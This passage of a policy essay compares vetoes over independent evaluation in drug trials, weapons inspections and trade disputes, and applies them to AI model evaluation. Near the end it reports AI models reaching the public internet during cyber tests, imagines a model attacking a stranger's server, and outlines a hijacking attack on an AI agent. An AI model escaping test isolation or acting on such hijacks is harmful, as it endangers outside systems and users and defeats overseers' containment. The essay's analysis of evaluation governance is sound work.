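In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a pharmacy researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug Synthroid with three rival versions of the same hormone. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker claimed that other versions acted differently in the body. Dong had published a letter that favoured Synthroid and one other brand over generic versions, so both she and Flint expected the study to favour Synthroid.

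Under the contract she signed in 1988, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". She assumed the clause was routine, according to *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA by one of its deputy editors.

By the end of 1990 Dong had found that all four versions were bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbed them to the same extent and at the same rate. Patients could therefore switch to a cheaper one. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of flaws and complained to the university's chancellor, but two university investigations found only minor problems. JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994. Dong withdrew it twelve days before it was due to be published because the university had told her it would not defend the researchers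 if Boots sued.

Boots had to consider the sale of its drug business as well as its market. The chemical company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion in March 1995 and made it part of a subsidiary, Knoll. Company employees then published Dong's data with the opposite conclusion, without acknowledging her team, in a journal where one of them was an associate editor. Knoll stopped blocking the paper in November 1996, after a report in the Wall Street Journal and a letter from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The letter said the company had misbranded Synthroid and had not disclosed Dong's results. JAMA published the paper in April 1997.

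The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that Dong's team estimated patients would save $356 million a year if half of all prescriptions were for a generic version. Over six years, that would be about $2.1 billion, though nobody knows how many doctors would have changed their prescriptions.

Knoll's president said he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Some specialists did doubt the study. Wartofsky (1997) published a long critique, *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations*, within months, and the American Thyroid Association's *The ATA Unveils New Data to FDA On Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine* shows that the argument over how to compare thyroid drugs continued. But those critics could publish their objections, and Dong's team could answer them. If the company had only wanted to point out flaws, it would not have needed a veto.

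The university's own rules should have prevented this. They gave a sponsor (the party responsible for a trial, usually the company that pays for it) at most 30 days to comment on a paper, plus 60 days if it wanted to file a patent. Nobody at the university checked Dong's contract against those rules before she signed. The American Thyroid Association, which received more than 60 percent of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against writing to ask the company to allow publication.

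### How common such rights were

Rennie considered Dong's case extreme, but the clause was not unusual. The best evidence comes from protocols, the plans that researchers submit to an ethics committee before a trial begins. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues read the protocols of 44 industry trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both, and so could have prevented publication. In most of the others, it could have created practical or legal obstacles. According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), none of the published papers mentioned the sponsor's ownership or right of approval.

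*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) covered a much larger sample of 647 trials with industry involvement, approved by six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of these (86 percent) the company could forbid publication or at least review the text first. The researchers could not say how many companies had a full veto, because the wording was often too vague to distinguish a veto from a right to review.

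The resulting papers rarely mentioned these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found journal articles for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those articles (74 percent) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but according to the protocols, 18 of those 25 trials restricted publication.

*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) draws on documents for a Danish sample of 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013, 32 of them sponsored entirely by industry. The sponsor could review papers in 30 of the 42 trials and delay them in 21. In 13, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. None of the consent forms told patients about restrictions on publication, although many people join trials to help others. Paludan-Müller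 and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

A company may have a right under a protocol and never use it. The nearest thing to a count of how often companies used such rights is a survey of 2,100 American life scientists in the same issue of JAMA as Dong's study. Nearly a fifth had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28 percent of those, or about one in twenty of all the scientists, said one reason was to slow the spread of "undesired results". The survey did not establish whether the sponsors or the scientists wanted the delay.

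### What reached the journals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, specify in advance how it will analyse the data, and hand over the raw results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to find out what the journals had left out.

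| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The published articles reported 48 of 51 trials, or 94 percent, as positive. The FDA had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. Eleven articles presented a weak result as positive by emphasizing a different result, and nine of those articles left out the planned main result.

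The published trials also overstated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients differ from one another). The average advantage was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, a difference of about a third. Each drug still worked better than the placebo when the researchers combined its trials.

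Turner and colleagues could not tell whether trials went unpublished because companies held papers back, authors lost interest in dull results, or journal editors rejected the papers.

The pattern extends beyond antidepressants. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined studies comparing industry-sponsored research on drugs and devices with other research. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 industry studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. The industry studies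 did as well as the others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so sloppy methods do not explain the difference.

### Did the sponsors cause it?

Cochrane's figures alone cannot prove that sponsorship changes results, because companies might pay mainly for trials of drugs they already have good reason to expect to work, or compare them with weak alternatives. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that they do both. Oostrom therefore compared trials of exactly the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, the drug company Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

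Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Differences in patients, doses and length of treatment explained little of this gap. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, most of it disappeared, which suggests that selective publication was the main cause. The study covers only antidepressants and antipsychotics, but it is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparisons.

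It does not isolate the effect of the contractual veto, however, because a company that runs its own trial can leave the results unpublished without needing a veto. In a rough comparison using data from Kasenda and colleagues, journals published 61 percent of the trials in which the company could review or forbid publication, and 72 percent of those in which it could do neither. The second group had only 39 trials, so chance could easily account for the difference, and academics were responsible for most of them. There is therefore good evidence that control by sponsors distorts what gets published, but only weak evidence about how much of the distortion comes from clauses like Dong's.

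### Registration before the trial

A company can hide a bad result most easily if nobody knows that the trial took place. Since 2005, the leading medical journals have therefore refused to publish a trial unless its sponsor registered it publicly before it began. Refusing publication wouldn't deter a company that already wanted to hide a result. But before the trial begins, the company doesn't know what the result will be, so it has to register if it wants to be able to publish a good one.

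Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was smaller after the rule took effect, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) found that among trials not registered in advance, the number of results jumps just past the usual threshold for statistical significance, which should not happen with honest reporting.

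The reporting of antidepressant trials has improved too, though not enough. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2008 study on 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 47 percent of the negative trials, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. They exaggerated the benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, or by about a fifth of the true effect, down from about a third. Registration may not explain all of the improvement, since the newer trials were also about three times as large and Congress had changed the law in the meantime.

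Selective publication persisted for one of the four drugs, vilazodone, whose two positive trials appeared in journals while its five negative ones did not. Turner and colleagues list public registration numbers for both positive trials but for none of the negative ones.

### Duties to report results

Registration reveals that a trial exists but not what it found. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to post a summary of results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the main data. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) reports that the law covers most drug and device trials after the earliest phase. The requirement applies even when results are negative or the product never reaches the market, so a company that vetoes a journal article must still post the summary.

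In April 2026 the FDA disclosed that 29.6 percent of the trials that were probably required by law to report results had posted none (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). The letters it had sent to more than 2,200 companies and researchers were only reminders (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). Formal notices of noncompliance, which can lead to fines, are a separate step. The FDA sent the latest two in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026).

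The European Union also requires results within a year and rarely fines anyone. In France, 69 percent of private-sector trials completed in 2021 had results on a register within three years, compared with 21 percent of public-sector trials, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Public hospitals usually have no product to protect, so neglect probably explains many of the missing results. A duty to report is useful partly because it applies whatever the motive, so nobody has to prove that a sponsor meant to hide something.

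### Journal rules and fixed review periods

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also tells researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to analyse and publish it. Editors may refuse a paper if the sponsor controlled the right to publish. This guidance has changed contracts very little. Danish protocols restricted publication in 91 percent of industry trials from 1994–95, 93 percent from 2004 and 91 percent of fully industry-sponsored trials from 2012–13. Companies also still do much of the analysis. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that industry analysts alone had analysed the data in 123 of 409 prominent industry-funded trials.

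The rule's weakness is that an editor can penalize a restrictive contract only by rejecting the paper, which is what a sponsor with a bad result would want.

Fixed review periods, such as the University of California's 30 days plus 60, deal with delay more directly. If the rule had applied to Dong's contract from the day Boots received her full results, the company's time would have run out in the spring of 1991. There is little evidence on how well such limits work. Paludan-Müller and colleagues, for example, did not report how long sponsors could delay a paper. Dong's experience suggests that a limit helps little unless the university checks contracts before researchers sign them and defends its staff if a company threatens to sue.

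### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers, like drug companies, often control both the product under test and the terms on which outsiders may report. They can also choose among results, for example by testing many private variants on a leaderboard and publishing only the best. Evaluators are ahead of medicine in disclosing limits on what they can publish. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of its strongest evidence, whereas most of the medical papers did not mention that a sponsor had rights over publication.

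Delay does more damage in AI than in drug trials. Synthroid was still on sale in 1997, so a result from 1990 could help patients choose. An evaluation of an AI model that appeared six years late would describe a system that hardly anyone used. Even the one year that American law allows for reporting trial results is longer than many models stay current. Repeating a test is also harder, because a developer can update or withdraw a model, whereas a pill stays the same.

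The FDA's power to demand data matters even more. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished trials only because the companies had already submitted the data to the FDA. No American agency has a comparable set of records on AI evaluations, so nobody can calculate what share of bad results goes unpublished. The European Commission can demand such records but does not have to publish them.

Even the FDA's power is limited. Synthroid had reached the market without proving its quality to the agency, because older thyroid medicines were exempt from the modern rules. The FDA therefore had no complete file that could have made up for the suppressed study. In that respect, Dong's case resembles AI more closely than the antidepressant trials do. The agency also struggles to get studies done after approval. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported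 that hundreds were behind schedule.

Secrecy is easier to justify in AI than in drug trials, because some AI evaluation reports would help attackers and Dong's report could not. That risk is a reason to withhold the method, but a much weaker reason to hide that a test took place or whether the model passed.

Evaluators could therefore adopt a register like the one for drug trials without requiring full publication. Before starting a test, Fenwick, the invented evaluator, would record the model, the danger it was testing for, and when it expected to report. If Halden, the developer, then blocked the report, the public would see an entry with no result. This would work best for tests with a question fixed in advance. An embedded assessor looking for problems that nobody has thought of could register only the general subject. If Halden never gave Fenwick access, there might be no entry.

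## Weapons inspections and trade disputes: removing the accused party's veto

No regulator has authority over governments the way the FDA has authority over drug companies, so states that agree to ban a weapon or limit tariffs have to police one another. A state that accuses another may later be accused itself. Nearly every state has an ally to protect or a rival to embarrass, so a rule that excluded every state with a stake would leave almost none to decide. Negotiators have instead written voting rules that let interested states take part but prevent the accused state from ending the case.

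### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse (Article IX, reproduced in *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry out the inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can call it off only under strict conditions.

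Suppose that Tarvia, an invented state, suspects its neighbour Orland of storing nerve agent at an undeclared army depot. Tarvia sends a request for a challenge inspection to the Council and the OPCW's Director-General at the same time. According to the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Tarvia must describe its concern, the evidence for it and the type of site, and name the point where the inspectors will enter Orland. It can withhold the exact location at first, as long as the Director-General can tell Orland at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

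The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. Neither Tarvia nor Orland may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 states can vote but the threshold stays at 31, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them decline to stop it. It also goes ahead if the Council has not reached a decision after 12 hours.

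The Director-General chooses the inspectors, none of whom may be a national of Tarvia or Orland. Orland can dispute the boundary of the site, but it must bring the inspectors to the site's edge within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree. If they don't, Orland's boundary applies, but it must enclose the whole area Tarvia named. Orland must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. They can stay for up to 84 hours, or longer if Orland agrees.

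Orland therefore has no veto, but it can have five days to prepare, including the 12 hours' notice, and that might be long enough to empty a bunker. Doing so is harder because Orland has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, and the inspectors watch the exits themselves once they reach the site. They can check departing lorries but not people or private passenger cars, so somebody could carry out a few vials in a pocket, but not a stock of artillery shells.

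### Managed access

The inspectors may not see everything inside. Suppose the depot also holds Orland's newest missiles. Under a procedure called managed access, Orland may cover the missiles, clear papers from desks and log off computers. It may limit the inspectors to a set number of bunkers, which they choose. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. Tests on a soil sample would then detect nerve agent but not reveal the recipe for the missile fuel.

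In return, Orland has to make "every reasonable effort" to answer the concern another way. If it won't uncover a long object under a sheet, it might lift one corner, or let the inspectors look into the room from the doorway. It may not use these protections to hide a breach of the treaty. A determined cheat would still try, but the inspectors have to report how much access they got and whether it was enough for their task. If Orland kept a bunker locked and offered no alternative, that report would reflect badly on it.

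Under a similar duty, OpenAI would have to offer Apollo Research a substitute for any dataset it withheld. For example, OpenAI could run Apollo's test on the data and hand over only the result.

Orland receives a draft of the report within 20 days of the inspection. It can point out confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons and propose changes, but the OPCW's staff decide which changes to accept.

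Tarvia and Orland are excluded only from the decision to stop the inspection. Both can take part in the Council's review of the final report. In that review, the Council considers whether Orland broke the treaty and whether Tarvia abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making Tarvia pay some of the cost.

### Why nobody has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States had asked the organisation for other kinds of mission instead, and it had worked in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere under improvised arrangements.

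Requesting a challenge inspection carries risks for the accuser. Tarvia would have to disclose some of what its spies know, and if the inspectors found an empty bunker, Orland could say it had been cleared. An accuser may also doubt that the inspectors would get in on time, because a state can slow an inspection without objecting to it if it has neglected the necessary paperwork. The OPCW reported that 51 member states had not yet designated the points of entry that the treaty requires, and that 20 had supplied no usable information about visas for inspectors.

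States do use a milder procedure. Any state can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another, which then has ten days to reply. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom made such a request about Russia on 5 March 2026, and Russia's reply is dated 13 March, within the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). However, the accused state supplies the evidence in this procedure, and nobody visits a site.

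The rules for challenge inspections therefore show how a treaty can remove an accused state's veto, but they don't show whether that state would let inspectors in.

### A vote to stop and a vote to start

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection can begin only if at least 30 members of the treaty's council approve the accuser's request within 96 hours. The council will have 51 members, according to the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and both it and the accuser may join the discussion but not vote.

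The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. They then continue unless a majority of all the council's members, 26 of 51, votes within 72 hours to stop the inspection.

The choice of rule matters most when a council is divided. On a hypothetical council of 41 that includes Tarvia and Orland, neither of which may vote, the chemical weapons rule would require 31 votes to stop an inspection. The test ban requires 30 of 51 votes to start one, or about 59 percent, which would be 25 votes on this council.

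| For inspecting | Against | Abstaining | Chemical weapons rule | Test ban rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 8 | 5 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 18 | 14 | 7 | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| 9 | 30 | 0 | Goes ahead | Does not start |
| 8 | 31 | 0 | Stopped | Does not start |

If 18 states favour an inspection, 14 oppose it and seven abstain, the test ban rule prevents it because abstentions have the same effect as votes against. Under the chemical weapons rule, the abstentions help the inspection go ahead. Many governments would rather offend neither side. Orland's diplomats would therefore find it much easier to collect 15 abstentions, enough to defeat a request under the test ban rule, than the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection under the chemical weapons rule. An abstention on the EU's scientific panel also counts against action if the threshold stays fixed.

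The chemical weapons rule makes it hard to stop abusive inspection requests. Russia's envoy to the OPCW said that more than a third of the Council's seats belong to countries with a single military and political interest, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Постпред РФ*. That would be at least 14 of the 41 members. A bloc of that size could not shield an ally from inspection, because it would be far short of the 31 votes needed to stop one. But if one of its members made an abusive request, the others could ensure the inspection went ahead by refusing to vote against it. The treaty's negotiators accepted some risk of harassment to make obstruction very difficult.

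Russia no longer has a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed to win one for the fourth year running, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді* reported. Its envoy said that other states were preventing members from choosing freely, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*. The treaty would exclude Russia from a vote on inspecting Russia even if it had a seat, but without one it also cannot vote on inspections of friendly states.

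There are good reasons to make a nuclear inspection harder to start. It can last 60 days, the council can extend it by up to 70 more, and the inspectors may drill if a majority agrees. A false alarm would therefore disrupt the accused state much more than a few days of inspection at a depot would. The treaty also provides for a worldwide network of sensors, which can supply evidence before the vote.

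But the test ban treaty is not yet in force, and inspections under it cannot begin until all 44 states that it lists by name have ratified it. Any one of those states can therefore block the whole system, including the rules that would prevent it from vetoing an individual inspection.

### Objecting to the inspectors

A state that has to accept an inspection can still try to influence who carries it out, much as OpenAI approves the members of some assessors' teams. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs Iran's consent to each inspector it assigns there. Article 9 of *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) allows Iran to object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any later time, and the agency must then propose a replacement. If repeated refusals would impede inspections,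 the agency's head can take the matter to its 35-state Board of Governors.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors at once. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023), the agency's head, said this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, who had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He called the move unprecedented but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it.

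A diplomat in Vienna said Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors from a team that already had no American or British members, according to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023). Iran's foreign ministry called this retaliation for "political abuses" by those four countries, as Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported. Iran therefore seems to have excluded inspectors for their nationality rather than their conduct. The IAEA could send other inspectors, but it could not quickly replace what the excluded ones knew about Iran's plants.

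The referral to the board did not help much. The board took no action at its next quarterly meeting, in November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*). In June 2024 the board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals (IAEA, 2025). Three months later Grossi told Reuters that "this ship has sailed" (The Star, *Return of barred inspectors to Iran unlikely*, 2024).

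The chemical weapons treaty has a tighter rule. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, a state can object to an inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. This would stop Orland from rejecting the team's best chemist at the last minute, but it would not have stopped Iran from removing inspectors from the list in advance. A duty to prove that an inspector is unqualified, like the one the EU places on developers that object to an outside expert, would have been more useful.

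Any such rule can do little once a state stops cooperating, as Iran's later conduct shows. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. IAEA (2025) reported that Iran passed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared it terminated two months later, according to Firstpost's *Months after Israel, US strikes, Iran withdraws from agreement*.

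New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped almost all its remaining work in Iran. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that by November inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025, and that in the latest quarter they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran could fairly object that one of these accusers had bombed the sites and that the agency's board includes many interested parties, but those objections do not account for the missing uranium.

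### From GATT to the World Trade Organization

Trade law has a longer record, because states have used its procedures hundreds of times. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that governed most world trade, a state could complain that another was breaking the rules, and a panel of experts would write a report. The report became binding only if the GATT members adopted it by consensus, meaning no member formally objected. The losing state was a member, so it could block the ruling against it. Until a reform in 1989, the accused state could also prevent a panel from forming.

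Losing states often chose not to block rulings, partly because they expected to bring complaints of their own later. But they were most likely to block a ruling when much was at stake. In 1993 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against European restrictions on bananas from Latin America, and the European Community blocked both reports.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced the GATT system in 1995, reversed the consensus rule. Members now set up a panel, adopt its report and authorise sanctions unless there is a consensus against doing so. To block a ruling, the losing state would have to persuade every other member present, including the state that won.

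The WTO does not exclude the two parties from this decision and does not need to, because the winner's objection alone is enough to prevent the ruling from being rejected. Excluding both parties, as the chemical weapons treaty does, would remove the one member certain to object, and the loser's allies might then be able to suppress the ruling.

When the banana dispute came back under the new rules, removing the veto led to a public finding and a penalty, but not to quick compliance. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States complained in 1996, and in September 1997 the WTO adopted rulings against the European Union, which could no longer block them. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose sanctions on about $191 million of European trade a year. The EU and the Latin American producers did not formally settle the dispute until 2012.

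### How the veto came back

Losing states could no longer block a bad ruling, so they gained a right to appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body was to have seven members, three of whom would hear each case. Members would serve four-year terms, renewable once. The negotiators kept the consensus rule for appointments, so any single state could keep a seat empty.

The United States used that power in 2016 to block a second term for one Appellate Body member, and from 2017 it refused to let the WTO fill vacancies. American governments of both parties complained that the Appellate Body took too long, treated its own past decisions as binding and invented obligations that states had never accepted. Some other WTO members shared parts of this criticism, but the appointment rule let the United States block appointments without their support. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three Appellate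 Body members ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal.

Under WTO rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has no judges, so a losing state can block a report indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this appealing into the void. Indonesia did it in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia had not caused the vacancies, but they allowed it to block the report, as losing states could under the old GATT veto.

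In 2020 the EU, China, Canada and others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead. States that join can again get a final ruling in disputes with each other, but the United States did not join, and any government that wants to keep its veto can stay out.

The negotiators could have prevented the deadlock by providing that a panel's ruling takes effect if nobody hears the appeal in time. The rules already gave the Appellate Body at most 90 days, but set no consequence for missing the deadline. Iran's 1974 agreement with the IAEA better protects against a party blocking a case by refusing to make an appointment. Most disputes about the agreement can go to three arbitrators, one chosen by each side and the third by those two. If either side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one.

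If a contract between Fenwick, the invented evaluator, and Halden, the invented developer, sent disputed redactions to an arbiter whom both had to accept, it would need a clause of this kind. Otherwise, Halden could delay the report by rejecting every proposed arbiter.

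## Arguments for and against a right to delay or stop an evaluation

The table compares the eight cases, with the last split into two rows. A party can block the test, the choice of testers, their access, the finding or publication.

| Case | Who may block | At which point | On what grounds | For how long | Who decides | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside assessors, 2026 | OpenAI | Test (through its scope), testers, access, publication | Security, confidentiality, technical infeasibility; none needed to narrow the scope | No limit | OpenAI; Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Largely, since Apollo and Transluce may describe refusals and redactions |
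| METR's reports | The developer | Access, publication | Usually any non-public information | No limit | The developer | Often, but not in every project |
| AEF-1 | Nobody, but an evaluator that the developer controls cannot meet the standard | Testers | Organisational or financial control | While the control lasts | The evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator publishes its checklist |
| Public benchmarks and uninvited testing | The developer; at MLPerf, rivals voting together | Test (by closing an account), publication | None needed for unreleased models on Arena; breach of terms or rules elsewhere | Usually no limit | The developer; at MLPerf, a majority of submitters | Rarely |
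| US and UK government testing | The developer or the US government | Test, access, publication | None needed; officials cited security | No limit | The developer or the White House | Sometimes, mainly through the press |
| EU law | A developer can object but not block | Testers, access, publication | Unqualified or dependent expert, excessive demand, trade secrets | The evaluation normally continues during a dispute | The Commission, then the Court of Justice | Not necessarily |
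| Drug trials | The sponsor | Publication | Often none stated | Six years in Dong's case; her university's rules allowed 90 days at most | The sponsor | Rarely from the article, though a register can reveal a missing result |
| Weapons inspections | Three-quarters of the chemical weapons council; Iran, for individual nuclear inspectors | Test; testers | Abusive request; none needed | The council has 12 hours to act; Iran has no limit | The council without the two parties; Iran | Yes for Iran; no state has requested a challenge inspection |
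| Trade disputes | The losing state, by appealing | Finding | Any appeal | No limit while the WTO has no appeal judges | The losing state | Yes |

Parties that rule on their own objections seldom face a deadline. MLPerf's voters have weeks to decide and the chemical weapons council has hours, but OpenAI and Anthropic can withhold material indefinitely. Early blocks are also harder to notice than late ones, because an evaluator can describe a gap in its report, but nobody may hear of a test that a developer declined. Removing one way to block can also open another, as the WTO's members found with appeals.

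### What the industry asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the fullest statement of the developers' position. The Forum, the developers' industry body, wants outside assessments to complement a company's internal safety work. Developers would bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". They would first check the assessors' security, then give them "only the minimum information necessary".

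This makes some sense, because testing a half-trained model can give misleading results and the developer knows best when a model is stable enough to examine. The Forum also points out that assessors' methods vary in quality and that few people understand both AI and a field such as biology.

But a developer that controls when a test happens and how deep it goes will seldom need to veto the result. It is also hard to define the "minimum" for an assessor looking for unknown problems. The Forum even lets a company's own staff do open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team whose work they examine.

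The Frontier Model Forum recommends comprehensive reporting and openness about limitations, and does not claim a right to suppress bad results. It says rules for sharing findings still need work. It describes all this as emerging practice, since no agreed standards exist.

### Trade secrets

A developer cannot take back a leaked secret, but an evaluator can still publish a delayed report, which is a good reason to let a developer withhold information before anyone has proved that disclosure would harm the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, which makes a model's weights very valuable to a rival. Evaluators have secrets too. If Halden, the invented developer from earlier, saw the invented evaluator Fenwick's test questions in advance, it could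 train its model to pass.

The best reply to concerns about secrecy is that a developer can usually protect a secret without stopping the evaluation. METR, for example, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). It allows only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model to know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules make leaks less likely but cannot rule them out.

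The remaining danger may justify keeping some documents from an evaluator or cutting their contents from a report, but rarely suppressing a conclusion. A rival who reads that Halden's model broke into three of ten practice networks learns nothing about how to build the model. The exception is a finding that is itself commercially valuable, such as how much a new training method helped, which Fenwick could publish as a range instead of an exact figure.

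### Dangerous details and dangerous tests

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. Publishing the method before OpenAI fixed the flaws would have endangered its customers.

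That is a strong argument for delay, but only until the repair is finished. Other details, such as how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, may stay dangerous permanently. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. Evaluators should at least state a test's purpose, method, model settings and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. They could still withhold weapons-related data and ways around safeguards, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains.

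In rare cases, even the result alone helps an attacker by showing which model is worth attacking. A short delay while the developer strengthens its safeguards is then reasonable, but an indefinite delay would leave customers relying on a model they don't know is unsafe.

Sometimes the test itself is dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during cyber evaluations run by outside groups. The UK institute had deliberately allowed internet access in one of them, while the security firm Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. If Halden sees its model attacking a stranger's server, it should be able to disconnect the model without asking Fenwick or waiting for a committee.

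This is the strongest case for a right to stop an evaluation, but a right to stop one in an emergency need not be a right to block it permanently. Halden and Fenwick could agree that either may halt a test, that both must record why, and that Fenwick may resume once the model is contained. If they disagree about whether it is contained, a third party should decide within a day or two.

### Mistakes and the right to be heard

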